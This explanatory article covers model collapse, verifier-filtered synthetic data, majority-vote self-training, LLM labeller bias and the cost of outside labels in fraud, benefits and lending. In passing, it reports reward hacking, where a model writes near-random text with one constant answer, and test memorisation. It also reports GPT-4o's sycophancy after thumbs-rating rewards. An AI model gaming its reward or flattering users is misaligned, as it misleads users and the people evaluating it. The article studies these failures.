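Researchers established in 2023 and 2024 that training on model output can degrade a model. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) recounts that Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 how models trained on their own output first drift from the true distribution and then permanently lose rare events. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which synthetic data making up as little as 0.1% of a dataset could stop a model from improving as the dataset grew. A fixed share of faulty data can set a minimum error that more data with the same faulty share won't lower, which is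 a different failure from getting worse every round.

In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that image generators trained on earlier models' output also begin to copy their training images. They trained the first model on 32,768 small photographs, then trained each later model from scratch on images generated by the one before. The early models produced new images, but after several rounds the later ones could only reproduce their training images. The average distance between a generated image and the nearest training image fell almost exponentially over these rounds.

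The training sets stayed the same size, but their images formed tight clusters that were easier to memorise. Entropy, a measure of the variety in a training set, correlated with the logarithm of that distance at 0.91. Choosing more varied training images slowed the change. Shi and colleagues note that the overall variance shrinks too slowly to matter much in practice, whereas the images visibly deteriorate within a few rounds. Developers should therefore check for copying as well as measure variance.

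### Keeping old data and adding new

Few developers would throw away all their human data after one round. Shi and colleagues cite work from 2024 showing that, under certain conditions, the error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it.

A small calculation shows why, and how adding fresh human data compares. Suppose a model estimates average height from 100 people whose heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its estimate will typically be off by 1 cm. The model then generates 100 heights around its estimate, and the next model learns from those.

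| Training data in each round | Typical error after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 generated heights | 10.0 cm |
| 99 generated heights and 1 fresh human height | 6.6 cm |
| 90 generated heights and 10 fresh human heights | 2.3 cm |
| 50 generated heights and 50 fresh human heights | 1.2 cm |
| The original heights and all generated ones so far | 1.3 cm |

If the developers replace all the data each round, every round adds another random error of about 1 cm. If they keep all the data instead, the first generated batch makes up half of the pool, the next makes up a third and so on, so each batch adds less error than the one before. The squared error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

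If a share *h* of each round's data is fresh human data, the error settles at 1/√(1 − (1 − *h*)²) cm. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. With 1% here, the error does stop growing, but only at 7.1 cm, about seven times its initial value.

The generated heights never help in this example, because they contain no new information about people. Ten new human heights a round add up to 1,000 after 100 rounds, and averaging those with the original 100 would give an error of only 0.3 cm. The developers would therefore do better to leave the generated heights out, but to do that they have to know which data are human. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse give no procedure for telling whether an unlabelled corpus contains synthetic text. Text archived before language models became common avoids this problem,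 but it contains nothing about later events.

Fresh human labels can also be too few to offset the model's own labels. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a college whose applicants adapt to its admissions model. The college starts with four records, two labelled "qualified". Four new applicants then prepare to meet the model's criteria. Only three are qualified, but the model accepts all four, and the college records the model's decisions as labels. People label two more applicants, one of them as qualified. Seven of the ten records are now labelled "qualified", so the next model accepts applicants more readily. In experiments on several datasets, with five human labels added for every 100 from the model, the model tended towards accepting everyone.

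Errors can also pass from one model to the next through inherited parameters. *SIGMA* (2026) separates this route from the data by running two versions of its experiment. One version continues training the previous model, and the other restarts every generation from the same base model, so that errors can pass on only through the data.

### When a filter improves the next model

A verifier is a person, program or model that accepts or rejects generated data before developers train on it. Its decisions can contain information that the generator lacks, so it may improve the next model, not just limit the damage. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens in linear regression. The simplest case is estimating an average height.

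Suppose the verifier has its own estimate of the average height and accepts any generated height within 20 cm of that estimate. If the model's estimate is lower than the verifier's, the verifier rejects more low heights than high ones, so the accepted heights average slightly more than the model's estimate. By the standard formula for a normal distribution with its tails cut off, each round shrinks the gap between the two estimates to about 77% of its previous size.

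Three quantities then determine whether one round helps:

1. The model keeps 77% of its original error. Its typical squared error therefore falls from 1 to 0.60.
2. The accepted heights are a random sample, which adds 77/*n* to the squared error, where *n* is the number accepted. With 1,000 accepted heights the total is 0.68, an improvement. With 100 it is 1.37, so the model gets worse.
3. The model takes on 23% of the verifier's error. If the verifier is wrong by *b* cm, this adds (0.23*b*)², or about 0.05*b*².

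With plenty of generated heights, one round improves the model as long as the verifier is off by less than about 2.8 cm, nearly three times the model's typical error. This assumes that the verifier's errors are unrelated to the model's.

### Where repeated filtering leads

The verifier has to be much better if the developers repeat the process. Suppose the true average is 170 cm, the model's initial estimate is 169 and the verifier's estimate is 171.5. With plenty of generated heights, the model's estimate is 169.6 after one round, 170.0 after two and 170.4 after three. After ten rounds it is 171.3, which is further from the true average than the initial estimate.

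A developer who tested the model after two rounds would conclude that filtering works. The acceptance rate would rise in every round because the model increasingly agrees with the verifier. The developer would need new measurements of human heights to see that the later rounds were harmful.

Yi and colleagues prove that, in general, the model converges to what they call the verifier's "knowledge center" as long as the number of accepted samples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the value the model converges to. If the verifier in this example accepted only heights within 10 cm of its estimate, the gap would shrink each round to 29% of its previous size instead of 77%, and the model would still converge to 171.5 cm.

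The researchers also tested filtering on an image model trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a second network, the verifier, picked the most realistic 10% of the generated images of each digit. The model's best FID, a measure of distance from real images, was 21.2, not far from the 17.6 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. But the strongest verifier had been trained on those same 60,000 images. With verifiers that had seen fewer real images, the model stopped improving early or got worse. The gains therefore came from real data that reached the model through the verifier.

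The same is true of the test on news summaries. The verifier kept the 12.5% of generated summaries that best matched summaries written by people. The model's scores rose over the early rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries did not meaningfully improve them.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied an error-free verifier, which knows the correct answer to every question and accepts any generated answer within a tolerance δ. Repeated filtering can then move the model towards the truth, but the speed depends on how much its answers vary. They call this variation σ̃ and compare it to a language model's temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are.

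When the verifier's tolerance δ is small compared with the variation σ̃ in the model's answers, one round of filtering multiplies the squared error inherited from the old model by roughly (δ/σ̃)⁴. This holds if the developers update all of the model's parameters and enough answers pass. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a variation of 1, the factor is about one ten-thousandth. If the model gives almost the same answer every time, however, the verifier accepts answers to the questions the model already handles well and rejects the others, so the inherited error hardly changes. Too much variation is also harmful because few answers pass.

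Stricter filtering can increase a model's error when developers update only some of its parameters, a common way to save computing power. In a simulation with 20 parameters, 10 of them frozen, the error first fell as the tolerance tightened and then rose. Errors from the frozen parameters remained in the accepted data, which contained too few answers to average them out.

A filter also affects which questions the next model learns from. If only answers to easy questions pass the filter, the accepted data will lack hard questions, just as a bank's loan records lack repayment outcomes for the applicants it rejected. Developers can detect this by logging the acceptance rate for each type of question and having people check a random sample of the rejected answers.

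### What makes a verifier an outside one

The calculation above assumed that the verifier's error was independent of the model's. Suppose instead that the verifier's estimate of the average is also 169 cm. The accepted heights then average 169 cm again, and the error remains. Suppose also that each new model learns the spread, and that the verifier accepts only heights within two standard deviations of the current average. The standard deviation then falls from 10 to 8.8 cm in one round and to 2.8 cm after ten, so the model becomes more consistent while its average stays wrong.

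In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) also distinguish consistency from correctness, since a system can consistently return the same wrong answer. They argue that AI agents should learn from events that an independent channel can confirm, such as a payment that cleared or a shipment that arrived. This is a position paper, and both authors work for Alibaba, whose business is online trade.

A verifier's verdicts are outside labels if they pass the same three tests as any other label. To be free of the model's influence, a verdict can depend on how correct an answer is but not on its other features, such as confidence or style. In practice, the verifier needs evidence that didn't come from the model, such as a known answer or the result of running a program.

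| Signal | Known chance of a check? | Verdict free of the model? | Right measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Yes, for problems in a formal language | Yes, if the model can't alter the checker | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one |
| Program tests | Yes, for tasks that have tests | Yes, if the model can't see or edit the tests | Only for the inputs tested |
| User ratings | No, users choose what to rate | No, tone affects the rating | Records approval, not correctness |
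| The model's own majority vote | Yes | No | Records consistency |
| A second language model as judge | Yes | Only if the two models' mistakes are unrelated | Depends on the instructions and the judge's knowledge |

Proof checkers and program tests come closest to providing outside labels, but a model can exploit gaps in what they cover. If a sorting program is tested on the same ten lists every time, it can pass by storing the ten answers. Developers can prevent this by drawing new lists at random for each test.

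A second language model is convenient as a judge because it can assess any text, but it may have learned the same falsehoods as the first. Suppose that 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and that the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Only 2.3% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the judge has learned five of the ten mistakes and accepts all five, that share rises to 6.6%. Asking the same judge again won't remove those five, and training on the accepted answers will reinforce them.

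### Training on a majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. At each training step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The training program treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model in the usual way, with correct answers, and tested both versions on competition problems that neither had trained on.

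At its best, self-training roughly doubled the model's original accuracy. On two of the three training sets, it worked as well as training on correct answers. On the third, a hard set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, it did as well at first, but accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. The self-assigned reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

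A model can improve without any outside information. Suppose its most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and it gives that answer 40% of the time. On the other 40, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its accuracy is 36%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer pushes the model towards its most common answer on every problem. Accuracy can therefore rise to 60%, but the model then always gets the other 40 problems wrong.

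Collapse goes further, with the model finding an easier way to make its answers agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small model after 846 training steps. The model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward both times because all its attempts at each question gave the same answer.

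Wrong majorities don't always lead to collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) describes a model that was trained on 32 problems, with almost every initial majority answer wrong, and still improved on two tests made up of other problems. The suggested explanation is that the model overfitted to those few problems without changing its general behaviour. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) describes the question of when such training works as unsettled. It examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards have a shared component, which can't cancel out the way unrelated errors can.

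Several newer methods discard uncertain votes or intervene when correct answers begin to disappear. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these safeguards make a model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Shafayat and colleagues recommend regularly testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy peaks. This uses outside labels only for evaluation, so it can prevent the collapse but can't correct answers the majority gets wrong.

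### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

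Thumbs ratings aren't outside labels, even though they come from people, because users decide which answers to rate and the wording of an answer affects its rating. Someone who asks about a weak business plan may prefer praise to an accurate warning, so the rating depends on the model's output even though the plan's quality is fixed. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

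The same weakness affected the evaluation. Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new model with those of people using the old one. The measures included thumbs ratings, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up would be expected to do well. Assigning users at random would have made the comparison fair, but the ratings would still have measured approval rather than honesty. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. The nearest thing to an outside label was the judgment of some expert testers, who said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the ratings and tests looked good.

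OpenAI's account is good evidence that ratings can hide a problem, but it doesn't prove that they caused this one. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have done harm in combination. The account describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. Ratings can still help find problems, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A company could get something closer to outside labels by having reviewers assess a random sample of answers, both rated and unrated, without seeing the ratings.

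### Language models as labellers

Researchers and companies increasingly use language models instead of people to label text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested this on 1.25 million news comments that human raters had already labelled as toxic or not, and found that language models mistake addressing someone directly for toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you".

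Among comments that most human raters considered harmless, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. All seven language models tested had the same bias to some degree.

The bias changes what a researcher would conclude about online arguments. People say "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are replying to someone. According to Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies, while the human labels show a fall of 0.12 points. When Yue and Vance changed every "you" to the third person in a 5% sample, Haiku's error in this slope fell by two thirds. Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the error larger, as did letting it reason at length before answering.

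A standard check of agreement with human labels wouldn't expose the problem. Yue and Vance give an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. A labeller catches 80% of them, and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at the top of a thread and one percentage point more at each level below. Its agreement with the human labels looks respectable, with a Cohen's κ of 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 points per level, even though the true rate is the same at every depth. Even a labeller with a κ of 0.9 on the news comments could produce any slope from −1.30 to +1.65.

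Correcting for the labeller's average error rates can make a false slope larger. The usual method divides the slope by the share of toxic comments flagged minus the share of harmless comments flagged. For Haiku this difference is about 0.46, so the correction raises the false slope from 0.93 to 2.02. The method assumes that error rates are the same at every depth, but Haiku's vary with depth.

Yue and Vance therefore propose buying human labels to correct the particular statistic a study needs. Their method, Threadsafe, works as follows:

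1. The language model and some cheaper classifiers score every comment.
2. People label a pilot sample, which uses 10% of the budget and covers the full range of scores and depths.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the conversation.
4. People label the rest in four waves. A comment is more likely to be chosen if it has a large effect on the statistic or if its label is hard to predict. The method updates the predictions after each wave.
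5. The final estimate combines the predictions for all comments with the errors found in the labelled ones, using inverse-probability weighting.

For a single statistic, a comment's sampling probability is roughly proportional to its weight in that statistic times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the predicted chance that people would call it toxic. With equal weights, a comment with *p* = 50% is about 3.6 times as likely to be chosen as one with *p* = 2%. The method also draws part of each wave uniformly at random so that no comment's chance becomes too small. Because every sampling probability is known, the estimate of a slope is right on average however bad the language model is.

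In simulated audits of comments that already had human labels, Threadsafe's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time with 250 or more labels. The intervals from PPI++, the tuned form of prediction-powered inference, contained it in as few as 55% of audits. PPI++ samples uniformly, so it seldom picks comments from small threads, which matter most when estimating how toxicity varies with thread length. With Threadsafe, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out the rise that appeared in Haiku's judgments.

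The method corrects only the chosen statistics, not the individual labels. A moderation model trained on Haiku's labels could still learn to treat "you" as a sign of abuse, even if the company training it had used Threadsafe to estimate the overall trend correctly. The human labels are also imperfect, since most comments had only four raters, who saw each comment without the one it replied to. In a subset relabelled by people who saw the earlier comment, toxicity still fell slightly with depth, so the missing context doesn't explain the rise in Haiku's labels.

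## What outside labels cost and how many to buy

A person can judge a news comment in seconds, so a thousand human labels are a cheap way to correct a language model's biases, but checking whether a household received the right amount of food aid takes more than a working day. An organisation collecting labels may also lose money on bad cases it lets through, trouble people who did nothing wrong, and wait months for an answer. Some of the labels it wants may be illegal or unethical to collect.

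### Five kinds of cost

Expert time is the easiest resource to count. American states review a sample of the households that receive food benefits from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). In the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the government estimates that each case takes 8.4 staff hours: 3 on the file, 3.5 on a field investigation, 0.5 on an interview and 1.4 on finding and analysing errors. State agencies review 46,418 cases a year, which takes about 390,000 hours. They also review 38,303 decisions a year that went against the household, such as denials, and each takes about 3.15 hours, according to the Food and Nutrition Service's notice *Information Collection* (2026).

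If getting a label means letting a suspicious payment or loan go ahead, the loss can exceed a reviewer's wages. A lender bears that loss itself, but in online payments the seller usually bears it.

Outside labels also burden the people under review. Each SNAP household spends half an hour on the interview, whether or not its benefits were correct. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, draws a random sample of paid and denied claims and requests the medical records behind them. Providers have 45 days to respond, according to *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. If a provider sends nothing, Medicare refuses payment for every service on the claim, as Palmetto GBA's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Question and Answer Fact Sheet* explains. A doctor who treated the patient properly but lost the records therefore isn't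 paid, and the label reflects missing paperwork instead of a wrong claim.

Even when a delay in getting outside labels adds no expense, it harms anyone the system misjudges in the meantime. In a talk published in May 2018, Manapat allowed 60 days for cardholders to dispute payments before using those payments to train a fraud model. Medicare's figures take longer. The 2025 error rate from CMS, 6.55% ($28.83 billion), covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024.

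Legal and ethical limits seldom have a price, but they remove cases from the sample. If the law or an ethics committee exempts some kind of case from random treatment, the estimates don't cover it. To correct for missing labels, a lender also has to keep data on people it refused, which Kozodoi and colleagues say raises difficult questions of privacy and consumer protection.

### The sample-size formula

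To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, an organisation needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

random labels. The value of *p* is a guess, perhaps from a small pilot, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the estimate that gives 95% confidence.

The formula gives 1,825 labels for a rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, and about 96,000 for a rate of 0.1% and a margin of 0.02 percentage points. At 8.4 hours per label and 1,700 working hours a year, the first estimate would take nine reviewers a year and the second about 470.

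Both margins are a fifth of the rate, so the estimates are equally precise in relative terms. The lower rate requires more labels because relative precision depends mostly on how many positive cases the sample contains. A margin of a fifth requires nearly 100 positive cases, however rare they are. A reviewer finds one in every 20 checks when the rate is 5%, but only one in every 1,000 when it is 0.1%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of labels at either rate.

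An organisation that only needs reassurance that a rate is low can buy fewer labels. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no positives, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Finding none in a sample of 3,000 therefore suggests a rate below 0.1%.

The formula assumes cases are independent. A thief may try the same stolen card ten times, and ten labels from those attempts give little more information than one. Manapat recommends treating each checkout session as a single case and releasing or blocking all of it.

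When positives are rare, a better sampling design reduces the number of labels needed. In the earlier example, 1,000 audits split between 100 flagged and 900 unflagged payments gave as precise an estimate of total fraud as about 3,300 uniformly random audits. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number further if the model's predictions correlate well with the truth.

Organisations with large samples can also save money by accepting slightly less precision. Medicare cut its yearly sample from 50,000 to 37,500 claims, starting with the 2025 reporting year, according to The O&P EDGE's *CMS Reducing CERT Program Sample Size* (2024). If the sampling design stayed the same, this cut would widen the margin of error by about 15%.

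### Labels for choosing between models

Comparing two models can take far fewer labels than measuring either one, because only the cases where they disagree affect which is more accurate. Suppose two fraud models disagree on 5% of payments, and the first is right in 60% of those cases and the second in the other 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a team needs a random sample of about 3,900 payments, but it only has to investigate the roughly 195 on which the models disagree.

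Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, ran 108 comparisons of four or eight models on nine datasets. In every comparison, labeling only the cases on which at least two models disagreed, 21% of cases on average, was enough to identify the most accurate model.

The saving disappears when the models' confidence matters. Many organisations let a model decide the cases it is surest about and send the rest to staff. Kuboyama scores models for this use with a measure called AUGRC, which penalises an error more heavily the higher the model ranked that case by confidence. Two models can therefore give identical answers and score differently. Suppose both call the same two payments legitimate, but one payment is fraudulent. A model that was surer about the fraudulent payment than the legitimate one scores worse than a model that was surer about the legitimate one. Finding out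 which model is worse requires a label, even though their answers agree.

On this measure, labeling the disagreements settled none of the 108 comparisons. Kuboyama derived a minimum number of labels that a team can calculate from the predictions and confidence rankings before labeling anything. In 96 comparisons, this minimum exceeded 20% of the cases, which ruled out a budget of that size. Even with hindsight, the smallest set of labels that would have settled the choice averaged 56% to 57% of the cases. In ten further tests on image classifiers, finding the best confidence score took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

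To be certain which model is best, a team needs enough labels that the winner would stay the same whatever the remaining labels turned out to be. A team that accepts a small risk of choosing the wrong model can often stop much sooner. If it needs certainty, it should calculate the minimum number of labels before it commits a budget.

### Stripe's random release

Stripe's fraud models had the problem that this approach is meant to solve. In Manapat's account, a model retrained after a year of blocking did much worse than its predecessor, although the method and the amount of data were the same. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan explains that a model trained only on payments that went through would "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models had blocked.

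Stripe's first remedy was to release a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, those with a score above 50 out of 100. Manapat illustrates the arithmetic with a million payments, of which the model would block 100,000. Stripe releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so about 80% of the payments the model would block are fraudulent. Since each released payment stands for 20, the 100,000 payments include about 80,000 frauds. Chargebacks reveal another 10,000 among the payments the model allowed, so it catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. Stripe also gives each released payment a weight of 20 when it trains the next model.

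Releasing payments at the same rate regardless of score spends money on cases that are almost certainly fraud, so Stripe made the chance of release fall as the score rises. It releases payments most often just above the threshold, less often at 60 and 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. For every payment, the system logs the score, what the model would have done, what happened and the probability of release. Stripe needs that probability for inverse-probability weighting.

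Stripe can also use the log to test thresholds it has never used. Manapat gives an example with four payments that went ahead. Two scored below 50 and count once each. Of the two above 50, a genuine one counts as 4 and a fraudulent one that scored 65 counts as 5. Blocking above 50 would therefore be right for 5 of the 9 payments it stops, or 56%. Raising the threshold to 62 would let the genuine payment through and still stop the fraudulent one, so every block would be right. Four payments are too few to support a conclusion, but with millions Stripe can compare any number of thresholds and new models without running a separate live trial for each.

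The method is weakest when weights are very high. Stripe's results fluctuated when it recalculated them over a rolling 90-day window, because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could move the whole estimate when it entered or left the window. A higher minimum chance of release prevents this but lets more fraud through.

### A month of releases in dollars

Consider a marketplace that blocks 10,000 payments a month, 6,000 of them fraudulent. Each fraud costs a seller $100. Refusing a genuine customer also costs a seller $100, in profit and later purchases, so blocking makes sense when the chance of fraud is above 50%. The marketplace releases some payments at random, with these results:

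| Score | Blocked before release | Chance of release | Released | Frauds released | Fraud loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 5,000 | 6% | 300 | 120 | $12,000 |
| 70–90% | 3,000 | 3% | 90 | 63 | $6,300 |
| 90–100% | 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 19 | $1,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 410 | 202 | $20,200 |

In the lowest band, the scores average 60%, but only 40% of the released payments were fraudulent. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 34.5% to 45.5%, entirely below the break-even rate of 50%, so the marketplace should stop blocking these payments. It would then admit 2,000 frauds a month, costing $200,000, along with 3,000 genuine payments worth $300,000. The net gain would be $100,000 a month, or about $45,000 if the true fraud rate were at the top of the interval.

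Releasing the same number of payments evenly would have let through 246 frauds instead of 202 and supplied only 205 labels in the lowest band, where the decision was in doubt. The drawback of the sloping design is that it yields only 20 labels for the highest scores, so the true fraud rate there could be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

The 208 genuine payments released in the lottery are worth $20,800, so the sellers as a group roughly break even. But individual sellers who ship goods to a thief still lose them, and the marketplace can reimburse these sellers from a fixed budget. Manapat uses $10,000 a month as an example, which here would pay for about half as many releases. The confidence interval for the lowest band would then run from 32% to 48%, which is still narrow enough for this decision.

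If the model had been right about the lowest band, the releases would have let through 262 frauds and cost the sellers $11,400 after counting the genuine payments, and the labels would not have changed the threshold. The marketplace therefore has to weigh a likely small loss against a possible large gain. If correcting an error of this size is worth $100,000 a month for a year, one month of releases pays for itself when the chance of such an error is above about 1%.

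### Lending to randomly chosen applicants

Loans are a more expensive way to buy labels, because the lender risks the whole principal. Of Monedo's 1,967 random loans, 66% went bad. Under the profit assumptions that Kozodoi and colleagues made, a $375 loan earns about $65 if the borrower repays and loses about $155 if it goes bad. The average random loan therefore loses roughly $80, and all 1,967 lose roughly $158,000. But the assumed interest rate comes from American statistics. At that rate, Monedo would have lost $21 on its average ordinary loan too, so the true cost was probably lower.

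By the study's lower estimate, its better evaluation method gains about $21 per loan. If random loans brought the same gain, they would pay for themselves after about 7,500 further loans. But the study's method requires random loans only to check that it works.

A lender can limit the loss by lending less. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial with a Nigerian company that lends through a phone app. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the company automatically approved 4% of new applicants whatever their credit score. It drew each person's maximum first loan at random from five amounts between about $2.75 and $35.75, and only those who repaid on time could borrow more. At the smallest amount, 1,000 random approvals put at most $2,750 at risk. However, someone who repays $2.75 might not repay $500, so repayment of a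 small loan may be the wrong label for a lender of larger sums. The company also still refused applications flagged as possible fraud, so the trial can't show whether those flags were right.

Labels also cost less when the lender collects them from applicants close to the approval threshold. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates that borrowers who only just qualified for a loan defaulted 1 to 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their group. Loans to applicants slightly below the threshold should therefore cost little more than ordinary ones, but they provide no labels for applicants far below it. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) also considers actions between approval and refusal, which could include a smaller loan.

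Weighting the lottery towards cases the model favours also works outside lending. In a marketing test on 40,000 prospective customers, *Affordable Uplift* (2019) estimated that this saved between €3,200 and €17,600 compared with choosing whom to contact entirely at random. The saving was larger when each sale was worth more.

### Fairness to the people selected

Random selection burdens people for no reason specific to them. A family with correct benefits has to sit through an interview, and a seller may ship goods to a thief the model had flagged. A loan granted at random can also harm the borrower. The Nigerian company charged 15% to 22% interest a month, and 23% of the borrowers in the study's sample defaulted at least once.

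But errors that nobody measures also harm people. In the marketplace example, the lottery released 120 frauds in the lowest band, while the model was wrongly refusing about 3,000 genuine customers there every month. In lending, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* finds that a lender that never tests applicants below its threshold can end up setting it too high and so selecting too few people from minority groups.

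Selection can even benefit the people selected. Among Nigerian loan applicants who would otherwise have been refused, automatic approval raised a measure of subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because they reported less depression. Björkegren and colleagues found no significant effect on income, spending or resilience to financial shocks. Their results cover 1,618 of the 46,937 people in the trial, and they surveyed people after only about three months, so they can't rule out later harm from debt.

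The case for random selection is strong when the burden is small and the organisation corrects the errors it finds, but weak if nobody acts on the results. Even a useful programme usually burdens some people to help others, so the organisation should reimburse losses, keep checks short and avoid picking the same person repeatedly. A hospital still shouldn't send home random patients whom a model flags for a possible heart attack, because compensation can't undo the harm, and it should look for labels elsewhere.

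### When buying labels is not worthwhile

Outside labels are a waste of money if no plausible result would change a decision. They are also unnecessary when ordinary records cover every case and the model can't affect them, as with a forecast of tomorrow's rain. A small shop that blocks 50 payments a year would have an imprecise estimate even if it released them all, so it would do better to rely on a payment company that pools data from many sellers.

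Random decisions can also leave the choice of policy uncertain, even when they barely reduce performance. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulated a debt collector that chooses whether to text, phone or visit borrowers, and what discount to offer. Making 8% of decisions at random reduced the score, based on the debt recovered, by only about 0.5%. Estimates from the ordinary records undervalued a policy of home visits by about a fifth, because the simulated collector contacted difficult borrowers more often for reasons missing from the records. Estimates from the random decisions avoided that large error, but their confidence intervals were about three times as wide, too wide to show which policy was better.

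The intervals were wide because the collector spread its random decisions over 44 combinations of contact method and discount, and only about 4% of loans a year ended in recovery. Making them as narrow as the other intervals would take about nine times as many random decisions, or 72% of all decisions. A real collector would do better to test two or three policies than all 44 combinations. The simulation's settings do not come from any real loan portfolio, so the 0.5% loss may not hold for a real one.

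A lender that can't afford to make random loans has a partial substitute for comparing reject inference methods. In 2019, Kozodoi and colleagues proposed counting the past customers a model would no longer accept after retraining with guessed labels for rejected applicants. A good change drops many who defaulted and few who repaid. Model rankings on this measure had a correlation of 0.41 with rankings on Monedo's random loans, while rankings on accepted customers had almost none. Another lender would need a random sample to find out whether the substitute works as well for it.
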